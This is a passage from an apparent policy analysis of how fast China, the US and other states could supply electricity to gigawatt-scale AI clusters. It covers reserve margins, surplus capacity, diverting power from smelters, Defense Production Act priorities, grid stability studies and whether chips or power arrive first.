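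The margin has probably improved a little since then. Conventional capacity, which excludes wind and solar, grew by about 100 gigawatts in the year to autumn 2026, while the summer peak rose by 50. The winter margin has less room to improve, because officials expect the winter peak to rise by 90 gigawatts, to 1,520. Winter peaks often come after dark, when there is no solar generation, and low rivers reduce hydropower in that season, so supply may no longer be tightest in August.

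Some experts infer spare capacity from the falling running hours of Chinese power plants. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, cited them as evidence that the plants could cope with any summer peak. From January to October the average plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output, 214 fewer than a year earlier. But new solar farms lower this average even if every coal plant is busy in the evening. Lin gives a more useful figure in Global Times' *China's power use rises 5.3% in H1, showing strong economic activity* (2026), where he says coal plants still have about 20% of their capacity to spare. That would be about 250 gigawatts, but the article doesn't say whether he means at the peak or on average.

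### The case for a very large surplus

David Fishman, the consultant who called grid connection a non-issue in China, is also the best-known source for the size of its surplus generating capacity. He says in *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) that the national reserve margin has never fallen below 80–100%, while regional grids in the US typically have 15%. According to Fishman, China therefore treats data centers as a way to "soak up oversupply". If AI demand grew faster than wind and solar, the country could turn to idle coal plants, which he calls "not preferable" but "doable".

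Fishman's range is correct only for installed capacity. China had about 2,380 gigawatts installed at the end of 2021 and a peak demand of roughly 1,200 that year, a margin of almost exactly 100%. This nominal margin has grown since then because most new plants are solar and wind farms, so his figure now understates it. The nominal margin is a poor guide, though, to how much capacity China can spare on a summer evening.

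Analysts at Goldman Sachs made a more careful estimate, that China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, three times what they expect all the world's data centers to need, according to Murtaugh (2025), in *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*. Murtaugh doesn't give the calculation, but the analysts must have counted wind and solar at something like their firm contribution, because official targets imply a much larger nominal surplus. Their note does refer to "effective" spare capacity. The government plans to have 5,400 gigawatts installed by 2030. It also wants to be able to cut demand by more than 100 gigawatts, or more than 5% of the peak, which implies a peak of around 2,000 gigawatts. The nominal surplus would then be 3,400 gigawatts, more than eight times Goldman's figure.

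Goldman's forecast surplus of 400 gigawatts would be a margin of 20% on a peak of 2,000 gigawatts. The government's target is a margin of at least 10%, so the forecast is compatible with the target but assumes that China will reach twice the minimum.

Both claims depend on a deliberate policy of building early. *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the chairman of State Grid says investment should be "moderately ahead of demand". The industry plans to invest a record 5 trillion yuan (about $700 billion) in the grid over five years. Officials expect electricity consumption to grow by about 600 terawatt-hours a year until 2030, which is more than Germany uses in a year. A country that builds for that much growth every year can supply a large new customer more easily than one whose demand has been flat for decades, even if both have the same firm margin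 today.

### Why China ran short in 2021 and 2022

China rationed electricity in both years despite a nominal margin of about 100%. The causes differed, but neither was a shortage of power stations.

In 2021 many coal plants lost money on every kilowatt-hour they generated. The price of coal more than tripled between the spring and October, while regulators let the plants charge at most 10% above a fixed benchmark for their electricity. Many plants therefore let their coal stocks run down or reported faults. By late September about twenty provinces were limiting electricity to factories, and in the northeast grid companies also cut off homes and traffic lights. Some provinces also restricted factories because they were about to miss their annual targets for energy use.

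In August 2022 the southwestern province of Sichuan, which gets around 80% of its electricity from hydropower, ran short of power during its worst heat and drought in about sixty years. The province had more than 110 gigawatts of power plants for a peak demand of about 65, a nominal margin of roughly 70%. But dams made up around 90 gigawatts of that capacity, and the drought cut their output by about half. The 45 gigawatts still available from dams and some 20 from other plants barely equaled the peak, and several large dams were still sending power to eastern provinces under long-term arrangements. Sichuan ordered factories to close for about ten days.

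The government has since dealt with much of the 2021 problem. In October 2021 it let coal plants raise their prices by up to 20%, and removed the limit for sales to energy-intensive industries. Since 2024 coal plants have also received payments for being available, whether or not they run. At the end of October 2026 power stations had more than 210 million tonnes of coal in stock, enough for 36 days. During the 2021 crisis, many had less than two weeks' supply.

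Fuel is still a risk, though. After a mine accident in May 2026, strict safety inspections reduced output in Shanxi, the main coal province. National production fell again in October, even though officials had called for more before the winter, according to The Business Times' *China’s fossil fuel power tips towards annual drop on green boom* (2026). The shortage did little damage because wind and solar farms produced so much more power that thermal plants burned less.

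Provinces that depend on hydropower have gained new connections. A line more than 2,200 kilometers long has carried power from Hami, in the northwestern region of Xinjiang, to the southwestern city of Chongqing since June 2025. It can deliver up to 6 gigawatts, about a fifth of the city's peak demand. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes a Chongqing maker of car parts that used to bring production forward every year to avoid the power shortages of July and August. In 2026 it kept its 100-plus production lines running at full capacity all summer.

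National demand broke its record four times that summer, and officials reported no general rationing. Even Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote that rolling blackouts were "not yet a distant memory". But the summer was easier than it might have been. *China's power load hits record high, may top 1.6 billion kilowatts* (Mo and Li, 2026) reports that the China Electricity Council, an industry body, warned in July that extreme heat could push the peak above 1,600 gigawatts. Demand peaked more than 40 gigawatts below that. In August, typhoons and heavy rain reduced the use of air conditioning, and households consumed 4% less electricity than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *8月份全社会用电量再破万亿，负荷创历史新高* (2026). The changes made since 2022 have therefore worked in a year of record demand, but China has not yet tested them in a year as dry as 2022.

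### The surplus is mostly in the north and west

China's coal, wind and sun are mainly in the north and west, while most of its people and factories are in the east and south. Before the summer of 2026, energy officials expected enough supply nationally but said some eastern, central and southern provinces could run short in extreme conditions, according to UDN's *陸今夏用電4度創新高！AI資料中心需求 推升廣東用電成長*. They planned to cover any shortages with power transferred from elsewhere.

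On July 14, 2026, these transfers between provinces and regions reached a record 278 gigawatts, nearly a fifth of national demand that day. Most of this power flow is routine. Long-term contracts and annual plans set in advance how much power many of the lines will carry, and the eastern provinces count on that power when they plan their own supply. According to the government, provinces had 80 gigawatts of capacity for helping one another in 2025, about 5% of peak demand. It wants to build more links between neighboring grids to raise this to 120 gigawatts by 2030.

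Provincial governments can also be an obstacle. They are responsible for their own provinces' electricity supply, and they often prefer to buy from local power plants, which pay local taxes and employ local people. The national plan promises regular action against local officials who interfere improperly in electricity markets, so such interference evidently continues.

A surplus of 129 gigawatts across the country therefore doesn't mean that each province has a spare 8%. In a hot week, Inner Mongolia might have coal plants standing by while Zhejiang, on the east coast, is asking factories to use less electricity. A cluster in Zhejiang can use only the power that local plants and incoming lines can provide beyond existing demand, which could be close to zero.

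The owner of a training cluster can avoid this problem by building where the surplus is, such as Inner Mongolia. Some of the data centers that answer users' questions will probably stay in the east, where they compete with air conditioners for limited supply.

### Whether data centers can absorb the wasted wind and solar power

The Chinese government wants data centers to use wind and solar power that now goes to waste. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, traces this aim to the five-year energy plan that the government published in June. The previous plan treated data centers as infrastructure to build, while the new one treats computing as electricity demand that planners should connect to clean power, partly through "green direct connection", a dedicated line from a wind or solar farm to the user.

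Ma's map shows the largest groups of data centers in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions with the highest rates of curtailment. Data centers would also give China a domestic use for its clean energy while other governments are objecting to its exports. In March 2026, China exported 68 gigawatts of solar panels, more than the total installed in Spain.

Chinese companies have not yet built enough data centers to use much of the spare capacity. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest US cloud companies spend about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese firms. He suggests that this is partly because Chinese companies also rely on partly state-funded data centers. In August 2026, China's internet data services used 10.2 terawatt-hours, an average of about 14 gigawatts.

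China's wind and solar farms can produce very roughly 2,500 terawatt-hours a year. The government aims to use around 90% of this, which allows about 250 terawatt-hours to be wasted. Ge Ju of the National Energy Administration expects computing to add about 100 terawatt-hours of demand each year until 2030. In annual totals, less than three years of that growth would equal all the waste the target allows.

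However, the totals leave out timing. Solar farms waste power mostly around noon, and wind farms on windy nights. If a region has unwanted wind or solar power for 1,500 hours a year, a data center running around the clock could use it for 17% of the year. For the rest, it would need power from otherwise idle plants or from batteries. Each additional data center would reduce both the power wasted at noon and the region's firm surplus in the evening.

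Ma's analysis therefore explains where Chinese data centers are likely to go and why officials welcome them, but not how a cluster would get power on a windless evening. A state that had just left a treaty would care much less about the price of power than a company does, so Inner Mongolia's coal plants would matter more to it than the region's surplus solar power.

### How other countries compare

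Fishman's comparison of 80–100% in China with 15% in the US mixes two measures. The Chinese figure counts installed capacity, while US grid operators give wind and solar farms credit only for what they are likely to supply when the grid is short. The US had about 1,280 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025, and its peak demand is about half of China's. On the Chinese measure, its margin is

(1,280 − 780) ÷ 780 ≈ 64%

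China's is 167%, so it still has by far the larger nominal surplus. Its advantage in firm capacity is much less certain. The official Chinese margin was below 10% in 2025, but this probably isn't directly comparable with a US margin of 15%, because US operators often calculate the margin before subtracting plants that break down unexpectedly, while the Chinese ratio probably allows for them.

The US average also hides shortages in some regions. According to Goldman Sachs, eight of the 13 regional grids were at or below a critical level of spare capacity by late 2025. In October 2026 the US energy secretary declared an emergency in PJM's region. PJM expected demand above 111 gigawatts in unusually warm weather, while nearly 62 gigawatts of power plants were out of service, many of them for autumn maintenance. It forecast that it would come within 900 megawatts of its minimum reserve on October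 14, according to Infobae's *EEUU declaró la emergencia eléctrica en 13 estados y Washington D.C* (2026). A single cluster of 300,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have used up that margin. The emergency also shows that spare capacity isn't always lowest at the yearly peak in demand.

South Korea's published margin is easier to interpret because officials subtract plants under maintenance and idle wind and solar capacity before comparing supply with demand. For the summer of 2026 they expected 107 gigawatts of available capacity against a worst-case peak demand of 98.8, a margin of 8%. That margin is close to the estimate for China on a bad evening.

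Among other state-directed economies, Dubai has a clear surplus for its size. Its government-controlled utility had about 17.2 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in the mid-2020s, including nearly 4 GW of solar, and demand peaked at about 10.8 GW in 2024. Without solar, it could have produced about 13.3 GW, or 23% more than peak demand, before allowing for breakdowns. Demand falls by around half in winter, when people hardly use air conditioning, so the surplus is much larger for several months a year.

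| Grid | Installed | Peak demand | Nominal margin | Firm margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,160 GW | 1,557 GW | 167% | under 10% in 2025 (official); 8–18% after sunset in 2026 (estimate) |
| United States | 1,280 GW | about 780 GW | 64% | typically 15% |
| South Korea | – | 98.8 GW (worst case) | – | 8% |
| Dubai | 17.2 GW | 10.8 GW | 59% | about 23%, before breakdowns |

Dubai may have a larger percentage of its generating capacity to spare than China, but its firm surplus is about 2.5 gigawatts, and breakdowns and a safety reserve could easily take up half of that. It could power a cluster of 100,000 accelerators all year, but a cluster of a million would need new power plants or have to pause each summer. Unlike China, Dubai would also have to import the accelerators.

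### A 1.5-gigawatt cluster on the Chinese grid

A site that draws 1.5 gigawatts can run about 470,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. It would add 0.1% to China's record peak demand. The most pessimistic estimate in the table puts China's firm surplus at 129 gigawatts, of which the site would use 1.2%. If the surplus were half that size, the share would still be less than 2.5%. China's peak demand grew by almost 50 gigawatts between the summers of 2025 and 2026, so the country accommodated another 1.5 gigawatts about every eleven days on average.

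The cluster would add proportionally more to demand in a single province than nationally. In Chongqing, where demand peaks at about 30 gigawatts, it would add 5% to the peak and take a quarter of what the power line from Hami can deliver. Inner Mongolia has more than 100 gigawatts of coal plants, and three units of 600 megawatts each could supply the site.

The surplus would start to matter if China built many such sites at once. Thirty of them would draw 45 gigawatts, about a third of the pessimistic estimate, leaving grid companies with less in reserve for droughts and breakdowns. Even then, any shortage would come only on the worst evenings of the year. If those added up to 100 hours, clusters used only for training could pause for all of them and lose little more than 1% of their computing time.

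## What a government can order, and what it cannot

A state with idle power stations still needs transformers, a substation and permission to connect. Its government can shorten the waits for these by moving its project to the front of a factory's queue, taking equipment meant for other buyers, taking power and substations from existing users, or waiving permits and studies.

| Order | What it removes | Who bears the cost | What remains |
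|---|---|---|---|
| Move the project to the front of a factory's queue | Queue time, including the suppliers' queues if the order covers them | Other customers, who wait longer | Design, manufacture, transport and installation |
| Take equipment meant for others | Queue time and most of the manufacturing | The project that loses the equipment | Transport, installation and any changes to make it fit |
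| Take power and a substation from an existing user | Most of the grid construction | The user's owners, workers and customers | The data center and the equipment between it and the substation |
| Waive permits and studies | Paperwork and the wait for a study | Neighbors, and other grid users if something fails | Construction, and any fault the studies would have found |

Market economies can give some of these orders too. The US did so in the Second World War and has done so on a smaller scale since 2025.

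### Priority at the factory

The main American law for this purpose is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president require companies to fill certain orders before others for national defense. *Trump's DPA Play*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that these include orders that help "maximize domestic energy supply". The government could, for example, make a transformer factory serve American buyers before foreign ones. The factory would have to pass the priority on to its suppliers, so it would also get its steel and copper wire sooner.

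Giving one project priority delays other customers only slightly, but priority is worth much less once many projects have it. Suppose a factory finishes four large transformers a month and has orders for the next 18 months. If the government puts two units for a first cluster of 100,000 chips at the front of the queue, every other customer waits two weeks longer. If it puts 60 units for ten one-gigawatt sites there, the other customers wait 15 months longer, and the last of the ten sites waits more than a year for its own transformers.

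During the Second World War, American agencies gave high priority ratings to so many orders that factories could no longer tell from a rating what to make first. In 1943 the War Production Board therefore began allotting steel, copper and aluminum directly to each major program.

The government is again invoking the Defense Production Act for a growing number of purposes. On April 20, 2026, President Trump signed several determinations under Title III, which lets the government pay for new production capacity. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) covers transformers, circuit breakers, substations and core steel. Others cover natural gas, coal, petroleum and large energy projects. Trump invoked the Act for munitions in June, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, and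 for oil again in October. In September, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) let the secretaries of the interior, commerce and energy use certain energy priority powers independently. Under that order, energy disputes between secretaries go to a council on energy policy, and also to the National Security Council if they involve military operations or defense infrastructure.

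Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* points out that the April determinations don't directly require companies to do anything. They allow spending, but little money is available. The Federation of American Scientists found that the main source was what remained of the $1 billion Congress had provided in 2025 for all uses of the Act. Hitachi Energy's new transformer plant in Virginia alone costs almost $500 million. The Biden administration issued a similar determination on transformers in June 2022, but three years later American buyers still waited an average of 128 weeks.

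Title I would be more useful to a government in a hurry, which could use it to change the order in which goods are made without waiting for a new factory. The Department of Energy has had direct authority to use it for energy only since March 2026. *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), dated August, assigns responsibility for the work within the department.

The Act can also expire. It lapsed from October to November 2025, and Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the lapse. Most of the powers were due to end again on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, although Trump's use of the Act in October 2026 suggests that Congress extended them. Congress could remove these obstacles within days if it agreed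 that a cluster was urgent. Otherwise, lawsuits and rival claims could delay a project even if it officially had priority.

### Power for Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows what top priority can do for a site that needs a lot of electricity. By mid-1945, the project's uranium enrichment site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, could draw up to 310 megawatts, according to Reed's *Kilowatts to Kilotons*. That is almost exactly what 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would need.

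General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, obtained its AAA priority rating in September 1942 by threatening to recommend abandoning the work, according to a summary of his memoir in bbnotes' *Book Summaries*. The rating alone was not enough. The Manhattan District's *General Priorities Program*, its official account of how it obtained materials, covers "expediting" as well as priorities, which meant following orders through suppliers' plants and clearing up delays. Copper was so scarce that the project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets of one enrichment plant.

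The choice of site saved the most grid work. Planners chose Oak Ridge partly because the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, could supply it. TVA's capacity grew from 1,493 megawatts in November 1942, when planning began, to 2,507 by August 1945, so most of the electricity could come from a large system that was already expanding.

The project also built its own coal-fired power station for K-25, the largest of the enrichment plants. Crews broke ground on June 1, 1943, and had the first turbine in service by April 15, 1944, ten and a half months later. The K-25 Atomic History Center's *Power House Area / S-50* gives a total of 238 megawatts from 14 generators. When construction began, the engineers didn't yet know how fast K-25's compressors would have to turn. The speed of an electric motor depends on the frequency of its supply, so they designed the station to produce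 several frequencies and settled the compressor speed later. A government could likewise order a cluster's transformers and switchgear before it knew which chips it would get.

K-25 did not have to wait for electricity. Crews started the process buildings three months after the power station and finished them in early 1945, when the first turbine had been running for most of a year. The hardest part was the porous barrier that separated the uranium. While the barrier was delayed, the army used steam from the power station in a smaller enrichment plant, S-50, which it built in under four months.

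The ten and a half months are a poor estimate for a new coal plant today, because they cover only the first of many small generators, and the steam was about 500 °C, cooler than in a modern plant. The precedent is more useful for judging how much electricity a government might divert to one purpose. Reed found that Oak Ridge averaged 269 megawatts in August 1945, its busiest month. That was about 0.9% of US electricity, not the seventh that is often claimed. China used more than a trillion kilowatt-hours in August 2026, so the same share would be about 12 gigawatts, enough for more than three million GB300 chips.

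### Equipment meant for somebody else

Taking a finished transformer saves more time than moving up the queue, because crews only have to transport and install it. A government can look for one in a factory, in a utility's store of spares or at a substation under construction.

The American government no longer has a general power to take property under the Defense Production Act. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. But a priority order can have much the same effect while a transformer is still at the factory, because the maker may have to deliver a suitable unit to the government's project and build another for the original customer.

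The main difficulty is finding a unit that fits. The Department of Energy counted more than 80,000 varieties of the small distribution transformers used in the US, and factories seldom build more than one or two large units to the same design. A transformer's voltages have to match both the incoming line and the equipment on the site. Units that run in parallel also need similar impedance, because one with much lower impedance than the others will carry more than its share of the load and may overheat.

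China should find it easier to redirect transformers, because its two big grid companies buy large numbers of them to standard designs. Taking two 240 MVA units for a first cluster might delay a new city substation by several months. If the units came from a store of spares, nobody would notice until a transformer failed and the grid company had no replacement.

The government can take only the transformers and mobile generators that the country already has or is about to finish, so a second and third cluster would be harder to supply than the first.

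### Electricity from aluminum smelters

A government can also close a factory and give its electricity to the data center. Aluminum smelters are the obvious candidates because each uses as much power as a large cluster, day and night. A smelter passes direct current through cells of alumina dissolved in molten salt, and liquid aluminum collects at the bottom of each cell. A potline is a row of several hundred cells connected in series.

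China produced 45.02 million tonnes of aluminum in 2025, according to official statistics reported in *China's aluminum output hits record while steel sinks*. Chinese smelters use roughly 13.5 megawatt-hours per tonne, so:

45.02 million tonnes × 13.5 MWh ≈ 608 TWh a year

608 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 69 GW

The International Aluminium Institute puts China's output slightly lower, at 44.2 million tonnes out of 73.78 million worldwide, according to Mysteel's *IAI* (2026). That would give 68 gigawatts.

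A closed American smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, offers a rough check on the figure per tonne. According to OKDiario, it drew about 480 megawatts and could make 252,000 tonnes a year. That works out at 16.7 megawatt-hours per tonne. Hawesville had been running for more than 50 years, while most Chinese smelters date from this century and waste less power. So the estimate of 69 gigawatts is plausible, and it would be higher if Chinese smelters were as inefficient as Hawesville.

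A one-gigawatt cluster uses as much electricity as a smelter making

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours ÷ 13.5 MWh ≈ 650,000 tonnes a year

This is 1.4% of China's aluminium output and 0.9% of the world's. A first cluster of 100,000 GB300 chips would use as much electricity as smelting about 208,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, which is less than one large modern potline produces. Inner Mongolia produces roughly 6 million tonnes a year, so its smelters draw about 9 gigawatts.

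The lost aluminum would be worth nearly $2 billion a year at about $3,000 a tonne. A gigawatt of AI computing would bring in five or six times as much, at the $10–12 million per megawatt that Pandey and colleagues estimate. Other Chinese smelters could not easily replace the metal, because the industry is already producing at about its capacity limit. S&P Global points out that aluminum is also essential for building data centers and power lines. Losing 1.4% would be manageable, but displacing smelters for dozens of clusters would make the clusters more expensive to build.

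China has enough idle power stations for a first cluster without closing any smelter, but closing one would provide a ready connection. A smelter that makes 650,000 tonnes a year already has lines and circuit breakers that carry a gigawatt around the clock, whereas a new 220-kilovolt substation would probably take 12 to 18 months. Many Chinese smelters also have their own coal plants, so the cluster might need little from the grid.

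A data center could use the lines, breakers and land of a smelter's substation, but not the special transformers that feed the rectifiers, which produce direct current for the smelter's cells. Those transformers supply a single line of cells at a voltage and current that servers can't use. Some smelters first lower the voltage with ordinary transformers, which a data center could keep. Many Chinese smelters connect the rectifier transformers directly to the 220-kilovolt line, so a data center there would still need large ordinary transformers. If given priority, these could be running four to nine months after the order.

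An orderly shutdown of a potline takes a few weeks, while workers drain the metal and salt from the cells. If the power stops for more than about four hours, the contents begin to freeze, and repairs and restarting can take months. But the smelter can keep running after the government makes its decision. If there is land next door, crews can build the data center in the meantime, and the smelter would lose production only once the chips were ready for the power.

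### Converted smelters and cryptocurrency mines

The Hawesville smelter is becoming a data center. Its owner, Century Aluminum, stopped production in 2022 because electricity had become too expensive. It expected to restart within a year but instead sold the site to TeraWulf, which began as a cryptocurrency miner. No government ordered the change. *Power trumps tariffs as another US aluminum smelter shuts* explains that technology companies were willing to pay more for long-term power. E&E News' *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* reports that heavy industry elsewhere in the US faces the same competition for grid access.

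The site came with high-voltage lines and an energized substation. In a filing with the state of Kentucky, TeraWulf says the local utility is reusing the smelter's transmission equipment to supply 482 megawatts, and TeraWulf will pay for any upgrades. About 401 megawatts of this will be IT power, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf's $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. The rest is for cooling and losses, so the total is about 1.2 times the IT power.

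TeraWulf signed an electricity agreement for its data center on March 20, 2026, and leased the site to Anthropic in July. It expects to open the first part in the second half of 2027 and the whole campus by early 2028, according to Techzine's *TeraWulf signs AI mega-deal with Anthropic*. If it keeps to that schedule, power will first reach the chips 15 to 21 months after it signed the electricity agreement.

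Most of that time is probably for construction, because the smelter's lines and substation are still in place. Waiting for permission could still delay the project. The state's utility regulator had not yet approved the electricity agreement when TeraWulf filed, and in August the governor had ordered data-center developers to show that they would protect households from extra costs. A government could waive both reviews to save time, but it would still have to wait for construction.

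The agreement also requires the US utility, in a severe shortage, to cut off the data center before it cuts power to homes and other rural customers. A state that regarded its cluster as urgent would probably reverse that order.

Cryptocurrency mines are easier to convert, because they already supply alternating current to thousands of computers. Their transformers may suit AI servers, but the buildings usually don't, since many are simple sheds cooled by fans. In August 2025 the cloud company Fluidstack agreed to lease more than 360 megawatts of IT capacity at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner mine in western New York and expected the first phase to open in the first half of 2026, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). That is less than 11 months after the deal. TeraWulf was already building AI data halls at the site for another tenant, though, so a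 mine where no such work had begun would take longer.

Hawesville and Lake Mariner suggest that an existing connection can keep the grid from delaying completion, even without government orders. Neither site shows how quickly a state could convert a smelter that is still running, but building beside the smelter should add little time.

### Orders to cut demand and to keep plants running

China has often ordered industry to use less power. In September 2022, a month after Sichuan closed its factories, the neighboring province of Yunnan, which also depends on hydropower, told its aluminum smelters to cut their electricity use by 10%. It increased the cut in stages to about 40% by February 2023 and let the smelters restart only that summer. At the peak, they had shut down very roughly 2 million tonnes of annual capacity, which corresponds to

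2 million tonnes × 13.5 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 3.1 GW

Yunnan's officials therefore cut 3.1 gigawatts of demand for months, as much as a cluster of nearly a million GB300 chips would add. They made the cuts because the reservoirs were low, so this did not free that power for anyone else. But the case shows that a provincial government can impose a long and expensive closure on smelters.

The Chinese central government's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining went further because it was permanent. Within a few months, officials closed mines that had used several gigawatts, many of them in Sichuan and Inner Mongolia. But researchers at the University of Cambridge later estimated that about a fifth of the world's bitcoin mining was still in China in early 2022. A few containers of computers are much easier to hide than a smelter, so an order to close a smelter should be easier to enforce.

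American emergency orders have mostly kept supply running. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a power plant to operate for up to 90 days at a time. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, he ordered it to keep running, and he has repeatedly renewed the order. The plant can produce about 1.4 gigawatts. During a winter storm in January 2026, he also let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers.

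The government of a market economy can therefore order an old plant to stay available almost immediately, which also preserves the transformers and lines that connect it. If a cluster could be built next to the plant, the order would save years of waiting for turbines. Outside an emergency, taking power away from a paying customer is much harder in the US than in China. American developers usually buy the customer's site instead, as TeraWulf did, and that can be just as fast if the owner wants to sell.

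### What happens without the studies

Waiving permits takes the government little time or money, because the neighbors bear the noise and smoke. Waiving the engineering studies is riskier, because a cluster's demand can rise and fall within a fraction of a second. A smelter may draw the same average power through the same substation, but its demand is nearly constant.

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with about 30 megawatts of IT power, and reported sudden changes in power demand on the order of tens of megawatts (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025, *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*). Fossil-fuel generators typically change their output by only 5 to 50 megawatts a minute, so they can't follow such sudden swings.

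The other danger is that the cluster disconnects altogether when the voltage dips, as data centers in Virginia drawing 1.5 gigawatts did in July 2024, two years before the larger event in PJM's region. Power stations are then producing more than users need, so the frequency rises and other equipment may switch itself off.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, calculated that the grid could safely lose at most 2.6 gigawatts of demand at once, and West Texas at most 2.0. In its model, a single fault on a 345-kilovolt line in West Texas disconnected 1.5 to 2.5 gigawatts of data centers. Adding synchronous condensers, heavy spinning machines that steady the grid, still left 1.3 to 1.9 gigawatts at risk.

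A first cluster of 320 megawatts is far below these limits. China's interconnected grids are also much larger than Texas's, so they can absorb a larger loss. A weak part of Inner Mongolia's grid might have a lower limit, though. A cluster of a million GB300 chips would draw 3.2 gigawatts, more than the Texas grid could safely lose at once.

Software can smooth the swings in power demand by giving the chips pointless calculations whenever real work pauses, and it is quicker to put in place than on-site batteries. At gigawatt scale, this wastes electricity worth tens of millions of dollars a year, which a state with idle coal plants could easily afford. With either remedy, the cluster can still disconnect in a fault unless engineers set its protective equipment to tolerate short dips in voltage, and they need to know how the local grid behaves to choose those settings. The essential studies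 for one known site take only a few weeks, so a sensible government would still do them but skip the queue.

### Embargoes and local officials

A government can compel only suppliers within its borders to give its orders priority. If other countries imposed an embargo after a state left an AI treaty, that power would help only with equipment that domestic factories could make from domestic parts.

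The US would be badly placed, because it imports about 80% of its power transformers. RMI reports that imports of grid equipment come mainly from Mexico, Southeast Asia and Europe, where the Defense Production Act has no force. The government could still supply a few clusters by giving them first claim on domestic output, but utilities replacing worn-out transformers would then have almost no other source.

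China is better protected, because it makes nearly all the equipment a coal-powered cluster needs. One traditional weak point is the tap changer, a switch that adjusts a transformer's voltage ratio while it carries power. Chinese transformer makers long bought the best tap changers from Germany and Sweden, but Chinese companies now make them too, including for the 220-kilovolt transformers a data center would use. An embargo would most likely delay the power supply by some weeks while a factory tested a substitute part.

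The government also depends on local officials, who have their own reasons to delay. The Hawesville smelter's closure eliminated more than 600 jobs, and TeraWulf expects to employ about 95 people there permanently, apart from Anthropic's staff. A Chinese county that lost a smelter would face a similar net loss of jobs, and its tax revenue would fall. Its officials might ask for compensation or propose closing a smelter in the next county instead. For a single cluster, Beijing could pay them or replace them. For dozens of clusters, it would have to bargain with many provinces at once, and each could argue that its own smelters were needed to make aluminum for the power lines.

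Other officials may comply too eagerly. If Beijing asked every province for a cluster, some would start building before they had chips or customers, as many did in an earlier rush that left data centers idle. Their orders would take transformers and substations that the most important site needed, so the central government would have to refuse some projects as well as speed up others.

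## Whether chips or power would arrive last

Giving a cluster's transformer priority brings the cluster online sooner only if power would otherwise arrive after the chips. Crews can build a substation while factories make the chips, so a state that needs ten months for the substation and eight for the chips waits ten months in total.

Chips and power both arrive in stages. In any month,

chips running = the smaller of (chips installed) and (power available ÷ power per chip)

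If a company has fewer chips than its substation can power, part of the substation's capacity goes unused. If it has more, some chips sit in a warehouse or in racks that nobody can switch on. Chinese companies are more often short of chips, and American companies are more often short of power.

### American chips and buildings without power

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to TechRadar. Microsoft was short of "warm shells", also called powered shells, finished buildings with live power but no computing equipment yet. In July 2026 Microsoft still could not build capacity fast enough and was rationing what it had, according to The Next Web.

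Two data center buildings in Santa Clara, California, stood empty while they waited for power. Digital Realty applied to build one in 2019, and six years later it was still a shell without full power, according to Fortune (2025). The other, a 48-megawatt building nearby owned by Stack Infrastructure, was also vacant. Government Technology reports that Stack expected no power before 2027, and that the city's utility is spending $450 million on upgrades it doesn't expect to finish until 2028.

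Nobody had installed any equipment in the Digital Realty building, so it held no idle chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that developers usually have chips delivered at the end of construction. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of a data center's capital cost, and owners replace them every three to six years. A chip that waits a year for power therefore loses between a sixth and a third of its useful life. A power shortage mostly results in empty buildings and late projects, and Nadella's warehouse full of chips is the exception.

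Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect more chips to end up in storage if buyers commit to fixed delivery dates years ahead. A state that had just restarted its own chip factories would be in a similar position, since it would be very unlikely to stop production over one late substation.

Analysts disagree about how many projects are late. Sightline Climate (2026), a market research company, counted at least 16 gigawatts of data centers due to open worldwide in 2026. Only about 5 gigawatts of that were under construction in early March, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports the company's forecast that as many as half of the year's projects could be delayed. Latitude Media attributes the delays to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition.

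SemiAnalysis rejects Sightline's forecast. It says satellite images show that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 gigawatts under construction. The objection is serious because the forecast depends on how many sites show no sign of work. Sightline also reports that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was late. That figure is better evidence than the forecast because it describes a year that is over, but it doesn't separate delays caused by power from delays with other causes.

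Outside the US, the wait is often longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the typical time from a project's approval to its first running chips at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the US, 34 in the UK and 42 in Germany. These figures include faster projects that start on their own generators. A German developer can buy Nvidia's chips on the same market as an American developer, so the extra 18 months come mainly from grid connections and permits.

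### Chinese data centers waiting for chips

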